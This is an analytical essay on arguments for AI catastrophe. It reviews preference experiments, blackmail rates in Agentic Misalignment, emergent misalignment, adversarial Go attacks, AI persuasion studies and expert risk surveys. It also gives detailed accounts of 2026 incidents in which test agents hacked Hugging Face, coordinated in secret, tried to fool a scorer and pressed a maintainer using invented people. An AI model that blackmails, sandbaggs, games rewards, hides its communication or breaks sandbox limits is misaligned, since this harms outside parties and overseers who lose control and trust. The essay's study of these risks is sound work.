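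That seems right for effort, but effort isn't the only way to act on a preference. A good surgeon operates equally carefully on patients she likes and patients she dislikes, but we would still worry if she decided which of them went on the waiting list. Similarly, a model that ran a relief budget would express its preferences through how it allocated the money, regardless of how hard it worked. Zhou and Ackerman mention an earlier study by Slama and colleagues that fits this pattern. The models' preferences predicted which donations they recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did a task.

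The last row of the table shows that models did worse work when winning would have funded something harmful, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed the outright refusals. If the models did this to avoid funding harm, most people would approve of the motive, but they might be less happy that the models quietly produced bad work instead of saying that they objected.

A model's behavior may not reveal what it wants. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) compared what models said they preferred with what they did in a simulated environment, where they could read letters on different subjects and some choices earned more coins than others. The paper acknowledges that in some cases a model may have been choosing only between more coins and fewer, with no preference about the letters.

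### When goals conflict with people

A harder test gives a model a goal that a person then obstructs. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic let 16 models handle a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the company was about to abandon the model's assigned goal, and an executive planned to replace the model that day. The emails also contained embarrassing information about the executive. Models from several developers used this information to blackmail him, and in one version Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs.

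Critics called the scenario contrived, and Lynch and colleagues largely agree. They had left the models few choices other than failing or doing harm, and had put an unusual number of important facts next to each other. They also said they knew of no such behaviour in real use. A model trained on a lot of fiction might continue the scenario as a story in which the embarrassing email has to come up again.

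Claude Opus 4, however, blackmailed the executive about 55% of the time when it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real, and only about 7% of the time when it stated that it was being tested. If the models had simply been playing along with an obvious test, they should have behaved worse when they thought they were being tested, though what a model writes about its beliefs may not be accurate.

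The models' developers had trained them not to hurt people, but a goal given in a few lines of instructions, together with the threat of being replaced, was often enough to outweigh serious harm to one person. The experiment is closer to a test of how these models weigh one consideration against another, and it doesn't show what they would rank highest if they could have anything.

In another experiment from 2025, a model's attitude to people changed although nothing in its new training was about people. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gives a user code with security flaws and doesn't mention them. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o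 gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

Pessimists and optimists can both cite this result. Bad training in one narrow area damaged the model's apparent values very widely, and developers could easily cause such damage by accident. But the model started to talk like a villain, not like a machine with an alien goal such as making paperclips. It was as though training had moved it from one kind of character to another, both drawn from human writing. Good conduct may generalise from narrow training in the same way.

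Training can also move a model's choices in a direction people want. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73% to 91%. The "citizens" were copies of a larger model playing people based on US census data, so the experiment shows only that training can change a model's answers, not that real citizens would want the new answers.

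### Whether more capable models are friendlier

The value premise is about agents much more intelligent than we are, so how values change as models improve matters more than the values of any one model. The studies mostly agree that preferences become more coherent as models become more capable. Wang and colleagues confirmed this with choices that the models had to act on, finding that more capable models have stronger preferences and fewer circular ones. More capable models also dislike tedious work more. Coherence doesn't make an agent friendly or unfriendly, but it would make an agent with bad goals more dangerous.

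Mazeika and colleagues scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI. They found that larger models were more averse to power that involved force, although a few capable models were exceptions. Models of all sizes had a similar, moderate liking for power without force.

Mazeika and colleagues also described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. The larger the model, the more it disliked big reversals. We would expect this if, as Bostrom predicted, agents want to keep their present final goals. We would also expect it of a decent person, who wouldn't want to start preferring a kayak to an end to poverty. But a model with bad values would presumably dislike having them corrected just as much. The researchers stress that disliking a described change is not the same as resisting a real one, and that their results don't show present models resisting.

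As models get larger, their utilities also become more alike, probably because they learn from much the same text. This suggests that training doesn't pick goals at random from all the possible ones. It also means that having many different models won't protect us from any flaw in the values they share.

Developers publish some evidence of their own in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to Wang and colleagues, the cards for several of Anthropic's Claude models report choices between tasks, but only by how helpful, harmless, difficult and urgent the tasks are and how much freedom they give the model. These are reasonable things to measure in an assistant, but they don't show how much the model would give up for people's wellbeing if nobody had set it a task. Trhlik and colleagues add that in the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model's preferences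 shifted substantially depending on who asked and how.

### From present models to a superintelligence

Every experiment of this kind offers a model only outcomes that a person has thought of. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, and a model could choose humanely in all of them while preferring something that isn't on the list. Suppose its utility is 90 for a flourishing humanity, lower for everything else the researchers wrote down, and 100 for some arrangement of matter that no human has described. It would pass the test. A weak system with these preferences would go on choosing flourishing people because it couldn't think of the arrangement or bring it about, but a superintelligence could look for it.

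Its circumstances would also change. Switching from a school essay to a video diary changed how Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked human lives against AI self-modification. Going from answering questions to being able to overrule everybody would be a far larger change, and as with the situation missing from training, nobody can safely set it up as an experiment.

Humane answers are also weak evidence that a model shares our values, because both sides expect them. Heylighen would predict humane answers because he thinks models share our values, and Yudkowsky and Soares would predict mostly humane answers because a model can know what we want to hear. Suppose a model that shared our values would answer humanely 95% of the time, and one that only understood them would do so 90% of the time. If we began by thinking the two equally likely, a humane answer would raise the chance of shared values only from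 50% to 51%, while an inhumane answer would lower it to 33%.

After a model's first humane answer, more humane answers to similar questions add even less evidence that it has humane values, since a model that only knew what to say would probably know again. A test better distinguishes a model with humane values from one that only knows what to say if the two would behave differently in it, for example because the model believes that nobody is watching and that it has something to gain, but these conditions also make a test look contrived.

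## AI systems against humans in tests and in real incidents

To judge how well an AI could bring about an outcome, we need contests with people and work that people also do. We learn little about this ability from which of two outcomes an AI picks when a researcher offers them. Some events of 2026 are also relevant to the value premise. AI agents taking a test broke into a real company's computers, and investigators could read what the agents had written along the way.

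### Chess with a piece missing

The chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and engines have improved enormously since. On the Elo scale, a player who is *d* points stronger than her opponent can expect to score

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. Engines get their ratings mostly by playing each other, so comparisons with humans are rough. But if an engine is 900 points stronger than a grandmaster, he can expect about half a point from 100 games.

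In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon won a six-game match 5–1 against the engine Komodo, which started each game without a knight. The Elo formula predicts that score for a player who is 280 points stronger than his opponent. If Komodo was 900 points stronger on equal terms, playing without the knight weakened it by nearly 1,200 points. Six games are far too few for an accurate figure, but losing a knight, about a thirteenth of a side's material by the usual count, more than cancelled its large advantage in skill.

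The same handicap matters much less against a weaker player, and less if the engine plays differently. An ordinary engine picks moves as if its opponent will always find the best reply, so when it is losing, it may just delay defeat. Programmers have since trained versions of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, to play with a piece missing. These versions look for complicated positions in which a human is likely to make a mistake, and they have beaten grandmasters in fast games.

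An AI's initial lack of resources would be a much bigger handicap than a missing knight is for a chess engine. But the AI might be able to buy what it lacks or persuade people to help it, which a chess engine can't do.

### A weakness that a superhuman player didn't know it had

In Go, players take turns to place stones and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo plays much better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second AI only to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of their games. The second AI wins by tricking KataGo into serious blunders, although it isn't good at Go. In the best-known version of the trick, it lets KataGo form a ring around some of its stones, then slowly surrounds KataGo's ring. KataGo doesn't react until it is too late to save the ring.

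Human experts can learn to do this without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the paper, won 14 of 15 games against a top program this way in 2023. The trick also works on other superhuman Go programs, and it kept working on versions of KataGo that had trained against it. In 2024 Tseng and colleagues tried three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers got past all three, mostly with variations on the same trick.

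So a system can be far better than people at something and still make mistakes that a careful beginner would avoid. A superintelligence might have similar weaknesses, and people might find them. But Wang and colleagues could play a fixed copy of KataGo as often as they liked and lose without consequence. Developers can test an AI in the same way while they still control it. In a real conflict, people might get only one attempt, and the AI could be looking for their weaknesses too. Wang and colleagues also needed another AI to find the flaw in KataGo, which supports Grace's point that we should compare advanced AI with people who have AI tools.

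### Persuading people

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this. In its experiments, 6,923 people held text conversations with an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them. In the first three studies, the topic was a British political issue, and people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

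The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. The AI still did better than they did, and better than every other group:

| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
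| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. This coaching made no statistically significant difference to how persuasive they were.

When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, it lost its lead and did exactly as well as the coached debaters. It normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The number of factual claims in a conversation explained most of the differences in persuasiveness, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. The AI seems to have won because it could say much more in the time available.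 This fits Bostrom's category of a mind whose main advantage is speed, and in a real contest nobody would limit that speed.

In a fourth study, which used real money, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence. This seems to weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, though giving a few pence to charity is hardly the kind of action against one's own interests that worried them.

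The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months after the political conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither canvassers nor AI had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

A small lasting effect could still matter if an AI talked to enough people. The conversations in the first study typically took 14 minutes. A million of them would take one canvasser over 230,000 hours, or more than 100 years of full-time work, but many copies of an AI could hold them all in an afternoon. Getting a million people to listen for 14 minutes would be harder. The people in these studies had signed up and were being paid.

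### Long tasks and research

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's estimate is about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

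An AI that succeeds at a task half the time is useful to an employer who can check the work, but less useful for a secret plan with many steps. If a plan needs ten tasks in a row to succeed and each has even odds, it works about once in 1,000 attempts. If a thousand copies of the AI each tried the plan separately, there would be a 62% chance that at least one succeeded, but the hundreds of failures would be hard to hide.

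Tasks that a program can score also leave out much of what people find difficult. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research questions with no score to improve. Kapoor and Narayanan, two leading critics of the competence premise, helped to design the test. The team gave each of the central questions from two unpublished papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and computers for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

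The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to those of the original authors. But both of their papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of these problems, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

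Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had done the work and may have preferred their own approach. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same ways. Taking power from people would also have no score to measure progress, so an agent would have to recognise for itself when a plan was failing. On this evidence, AI systems from mid-2026 were poor at that, though newer models may do better.

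### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the break-in, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents wrote to themselves and to one another. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying this material.

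OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each of which requires an agent to break into a program through a specific flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and separate from one another. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

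Many of the tasks were probably impossible, and 198 of them have never been solved by any model. Some agents with tasks like these started looking for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal system. Over about five days, roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right piece of data for any task without using the intended flaw. They could have submitted it and received full marks, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that a scoring program would read their records and disqualify any agent that had cheated. They spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI had not set up, and around 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the check worked.

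In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one machine in Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They ran commands on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI writes that the agents "successfully completed" their objectives, but METR found that, during the period it studied, they never discovered a general way to fool the scorer.

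Human defenders were only partly responsible for ending the attack. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all 11 that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. OpenAI noticed nothing until 19 July, when an alarm went off about agents attacking its own research systems, and on 20 July it linked them to the attack on Hugging Face. It then stopped the tests and began to shut down the models.

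Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported earlier signs. Agents had been leaving notes for one another since May. On 27 June OpenAI's staff traced an alert to agents misusing the shared system, but decided they didn't need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents overloaded the system and it failed. OpenAI found that someone had gained administrator control of it. The company made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, the agents found a new way to communicate.

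OpenAI caught several AI agents, but according to its report, the significance of the messages between agents "was not apparent to leaders" responsible for responding to incidents. This weakens one objection to Karnofsky's story of a conspiracy among AI copies, which was that people would only have to catch one of them.

### How the agents worked together

Karnofsky's argument from numbers also depends on copies of an AI cooperating, and these agents mostly did. METR looked at the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for some hours when the attack began, and found that more than 90% quickly joined in. They divided up the work, asked one another's permission before risky steps, and almost never bargained. METR didn't see any of them try to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

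Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts, so that the group could learn how the scoring worked. Coordinators pressured agents with little time left to volunteer. One agent told another to go ahead "if you accept permadeath". Of the common instrumental goals, these agents pursued access and resources much more than survival. This fits Bostrom's exception for software that can copy itself.

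The agents' cooperation also had weaknesses. They sometimes got in one another's way, and they confidently predicted events that never happened. Their worst weakness was a shared false belief about the scorer. If one human in a group of 1,200 had handed in the answer to see what happened, the others could have learned that there was nothing to fool. The agents set up experiments of this general kind but never learned that their belief was false.

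A few agents had ethical objections. One decided not to take part because the activity was malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to his data because that would be a form of manipulation, and the agent that had proposed the email obeyed. But METR's search found at most six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, and none did so. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it.

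METR warns that its investigators could read only a small part of the material. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the rest, but it made mistakes and tended to take the agents' point of view. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so METR can't rule out that it misled the investigators.

### Agents on the open internet

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour later the same month. Like OpenAI, it was measuring how well models could carry out attacks. It ran its tests on "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

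Agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. Most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity, so they were not 19 independent events.

In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused to accept the code. Someone else who received a suspicious file opened it only in a secure environment. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic and stopped every run within an hour.

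The agent was much less successful at persuading people here than the AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, although both used text. The maintainer had good reason to be suspicious and could take as long as he liked to inspect the code, whereas someone chatting about politics for a few minutes can do little to check an AI's claims. People may therefore be safest from persuasion when they can check what they are being asked to accept. Even so, AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

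AISI thinks that the agents acted this way to complete the task. Because of an error in the instructions, some of them wrongly believed that they couldn't complete it without going beyond what AISI intended. But others did the same things when they had all the information they needed. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, but nobody had told them not to either. AISI is unsure whether the agents knew that the people were real, or to what extent they thought they were in a fictional test.

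### Ignoring limits and opposing people

The agents cared more about a test result than about other people's property, which fits the value premise, but neither investigation found agents that wanted to harm people or rule them. METR had an AI sort the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack on Hugging Face, allowing more than one reason per agent. By its count, 97 wanted to learn about the scorer or reach it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 wanted access or resources more generally. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

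The agents knew they were breaking the rules. One wrote that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then continued, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This tells us only a little about an agent's values. Suppose that passing the test is worth 10 to an agent and that its aversion to breaking into a company is *c*, based on whatever weight it gives to other people's property. It attacks if *c* is below 10, so an attack doesn't tell us whether *c* is 0 or 9. It also tells us nothing about how much the agent would mind killing someone. One agent that continued the attack still refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because of the "huge ethical risks", so at least some of the agents seem to have given some harms enough weight to affect what they did.

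OpenAI traces the behaviour to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent gained access to the hidden program, copied it, and got full reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating increased during the training that led to the research model. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect this, since OpenAI wanted honest solutions but rewarded a result that usually, though not always, came from them. But the lesson the model learned was fairly ordinary, since human students also learn to cheat when cheating works.

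The behaviour also depended heavily on the circumstances. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave agents the instructions and software that its customers' agents normally use, and their tendency to break into systems outside their task fell by more than 99%. If the agents had a fixed goal opposed to people, we would not expect this change to make so much difference, unless they were hiding the goal. But these agents were bad at hiding things from people and seldom tried, and most of their deception was aimed at the imaginary examiner.

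Cutting the share of agents that join an attack to 1% of its earlier level isn't enough if there are many agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands. If there were 20,000 and 700 joined the attack, a hundredfold reduction would leave seven. That could still be too many, because the main message board began with one agent asking for help.

There is strong evidence that these systems may ignore limits that get in their way, but only weak evidence that they have a lasting goal opposed to humans. The difference may matter less than it seems for whether they come into conflict with people. An agent whose only goal is to finish its task can still come into conflict with anyone who tries to stop it, and a more capable agent will do more damage. But people have a better chance of correcting a habit of ignoring limits than a settled goal that the agent tries to protect. METR did not investigate whether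 the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances.

### From one company to a whole society

It is hard to judge the competence premise from these incidents, because neither side was really trying to defeat the other. The agents were trying to score well on a test, and they broke into Hugging Face to do so. An AI seeking power would have more reason to wait for a good opportunity, as Karnofsky expects. OpenAI did not realise for more than a week that an attack was happening.

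The agents' success was also limited. They were attacking software, the area where AI is strongest and where an attacker needs no factories or land. Even a complete victory over Hugging Face would have given them only one company's data and computers. They would still have depended on people to supply electricity and repair machines. The models also ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could turn them off once it understood what was happening.

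Turning the agents off did not always undo what they had done. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material the earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access to the shared system. In AISI's tests, one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents followed them. Each new agent could pick up where others had stopped, so neither group needed a long-lived agent with its own plan.

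One of the investigators, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last one we get. Much depends on whether people learn from such events faster than AI improves. OpenAI and AISI have both promised better monitoring and tighter control of internet access. These measures would probably have stopped the July 2026 attacks much earlier, but the agents they will have to stop in future are likely to be more capable.

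## What experts believe about the premises

An expert who puts the chance of catastrophe from AI at 10% has told us little about what she thinks of the premises. She may be almost certain that a superintelligence would have strange values but doubt that it could defeat people. She may believe the reverse, or think that nobody will build a superintelligence this century. To find out, we need her probability for each premise.

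### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gave such probabilities for an existential catastrophe by 2070. By existential catastrophe, he roughly means an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures open to humanity. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. The systems also make plans and understand how power over people would help those plans succeed. He estimated each probability assuming that all the earlier steps had come true.

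| Step | Probability | Running product | Part of the four-step argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | Whether the agent will exist |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Whether the agent will exist |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | Value premise |
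| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Conflict step |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | Competence premise |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | Conclusion |

In one line, 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

The last column is only a rough match. An AI could rank something above human flourishing without seeking power, so someone who gave Carlsmith's third step 40% might give the value premise a much higher probability. The first step already includes part of the competence premise, since these systems outperform people by definition. Carlsmith gives the fifth step 40% mostly because he thinks people might well recover after the first disasters. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, and he thinks damage on that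 scale might lead to recalls, new laws or even worldwide bans.

Someone who was sure people will build such systems could drop the first two steps, and the other four would give about 10%. Raising both 40% figures to 80% as well would give about 40%. Carlsmith's own low and high figures gave a similar spread, from about 1% to about 40%. He also admits that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

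In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His note gives only the new total, so we can't tell whether he had become more worried about values, competence, or how soon the systems would arrive.

### Multiplying uncertain steps

Carlsmith warns that a calculation like this can easily go wrong. One danger is that people don't really imagine the earlier steps coming true before they judge the next one. Suppose you think AI will turn out either hard or easy to control, with even odds, and that three things have to go wrong for a catastrophe. Each has a 90% chance of going wrong if control is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Taken separately, each has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But the correct answer is

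½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.1³ = 36.5%,

because the failures tend to come together. After the first one, you should suspect that control is hard and raise the chance of the next from 50% to 82%.

Another danger is that the answer depends on how many steps we divide the argument into. Someone who is reluctant to give any step more than 90% can't get above 53% with six steps, or above 12% with twenty. Carlsmith therefore tried a version with three steps, 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, since he was already used to his first set of figures and tried to keep the versions consistent. He also points out that catastrophe could happen without all six steps, for example if someone built a dangerous system out of curiosity. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

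It doesn't follow that we should skip the steps and guess the total. A single guess can hide how many things have to happen.

Dung, whose case against a necessarily moral superintelligence came up earlier, defends a much stronger conclusion than Carlsmith's, that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. His argument has five premises:

1. By 2100, people will be able to build AI that is capable of disempowering humanity.
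2. If they can build it, they will.
3. If they build it, some of it will be misaligned.
4. Some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity.
5. If it tries, it will succeed.

The argument is valid, so its conclusion is true if all its premises are. Dung counts only the first four as substantive, because he calls an AI "capable" of disempowering humanity only if an attempt by it would succeed. The fifth premise then follows from this definition, and the first premise contains the whole claim about competence.

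An argument can be valid even if its premises are uncertain. Four equally probable premises have an even chance of all being true only if each has a probability of about 84%, given the ones before it. Dung invites readers to supply their own probabilities.

He supports the third premise partly by pointing out that many groups might build powerful AI. If 20 developers each had an independent 10% chance of building a misaligned system, the chance that at least one did would be 88%. But the other 19 developers might have AI that could help defend people, which would make it harder for the misaligned system to be "capable" in Dung's sense.

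### Surveys of AI researchers

Few researchers have published a probability for each step, but thousands have given an overall figure. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace ran its survey of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. She and her colleagues invite people who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Among other things, they ask how likely future advances in AI are to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

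AI Impacts' 2023 survey received 2,778 responses. One of several versions of the extinction question received 1,321 answers, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives the main results.

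| | 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 2,778 (15% of those invited) | 2,052 (10%), of which AI Impacts analysed 1,580 |
| Median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 10% |
| Mean probability | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Year by which machines have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 2042 |

The median doubled, but opinion may have changed much less. IFLScience reports that in 2023 the share of people who gave more than about a 10% chance was already between 41% and 51%, depending on the version of the question. In 2024 the share who gave at least 10% was 51% across the versions. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few people near the middle change their answers.

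These figures don't measure what researchers think about either premise. They also cover more than the four-step argument, because they might include permanent rule by a dictator with obedient AI.

### Wording, selection and past forecasts

In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers a version of the question limited to the next 100 years, and the typical answer was still 5%. Researchers may expect nearly all the danger to come within a century, or many of them may have paid little attention to the time limit.

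Wording makes a much bigger difference to forecasts of when AI will arrive. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For the automation of every *occupation*, the even-chance date was 2098. The 56-year gap is hard to explain, since an occupation consists largely of tasks, and AI Impacts doesn't know why it is so large.

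The word "catastrophic" can also mislead. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. Losses of $100 billion were enough to count as catastrophic, which is less than the roughly $160 billion that Hurricane Katrina cost by Carlsmith's figures. The results therefore can't be compared directly with those of the AI Impacts surveys, which sound far less alarming.

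The survey's results also depend on who answers. Nine in ten of those invited in 2024 did not reply, and their views are unknown. If their mean estimate were 5%, the mean for everyone invited would be about 6% instead of 18%. If they were more worried than those who replied, it would be higher than 18%. AI Impacts thinks the survey probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it draws on.

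Some people who have worked at those companies give much higher numbers. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who puts the risk of extinction at about 50%, and Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, who puts it above 10% within the next decade. But we hear most from people who want to speak. Irving gave his estimate in an interview series by the non-profit Palisade Research. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they include too many members of safety teams to be representative.

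Before a Harvard event on existential risk began, the audience answered a slightly different version of the AI Impacts question, and their mean answer was 50.5%. People who already believe that AI might kill everyone are presumably more likely to attend such an event. Carlsmith worries that a similar selection effect may shape his own views, because most of the people he discusses AI with are friends and colleagues already concerned about it.

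Even a representative group of experts could be wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that experts have no track record at predicting AGI. It also cites a small set of past forecasts that put AGI roughly 15 to 25 years away regardless of when people made them. The AI Impacts surveys don't fit this pattern well. Their forecast for when AI could do every task was 2061 in 2016 (45 years away) and 2042 in 2024 (18 years away). But those dates are so far apart that at least one must be badly wrong.

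*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Their answer of about 10% matches the researchers' latest median. But the models were trained on human writing, including a good deal about this question, so surveying them does not provide 241 independent expert opinions.

### Where optimists and pessimists disagree

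We learn more about the premises from studies of people's reasons than from an average probability. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to extract chains of reasoning from the Lex Fridman podcast, where many leading AI researchers and executives have appeared. They found 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and 87 optimistic ones.

Twelve speakers argued from misaligned goals, and their reasoning contains both premises and the conflict step. Four speakers relied mainly on the competence premise, arguing from an intelligence gap that people can't control or bargain with something much smarter than they are.

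The optimists reject different parts of the argument. The last column of the table below shows which part each reply most directly contradicts. Some speakers may appear in more than one row.

| Optimists' reply | Speakers | What it denies |
|---|---|---|
| There is no credible near-term path to superintelligence | 10 | That the agent will exist soon |
| The danger is human misuse, because AI is a tool with no will of its own | 8 | That AI will have goals of its own |
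| AI did not evolve, so it has no drive to survive or dominate | 5 | The conflict step |
| Real intelligence would not pursue one goal at any cost | 4 | The value premise |
| People can keep AI under control with oversight and safeguards | 4 | The competence premise |

Optimists who give either of the two most popular replies deny that there will be a superintelligent agent, at least soon. They don't dispute what such an agent would want or whether it could win, so they could accept both premises and might become pessimists if someone built one. The interviews date from 2018 to March 2026, so a guest who saw no path to superintelligence in an early episode may see one now.

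The speakers seldom disagree about what is good. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer and leading optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control is impossible, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulation by other AIs, as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy answers that people get no second chance with an existential risk.

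Across all the opposing pairs, about 40% of the basic disagreements were about what causes what and 26% were about forecasts. Only 19% were about present facts and 11% about values. Podcast guests are not a random sample, and language models sorted the disagreements, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But the Forecasting Research Institute had sceptical and concerned experts work through their differences for months, and reached a similar conclusion. *Why They Disagree* reports that the experts reached little agreement and differed mainly over forecasts and causes, with little moral conflict.

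The two sides want much the same thing and disagree about causes, which is encouraging because evidence can in principle settle that kind of disagreement. Twelve speakers fear misaligned goals and ten see no path to superintelligence, but those numbers can't settle it, and a podcast host chose all the speakers.

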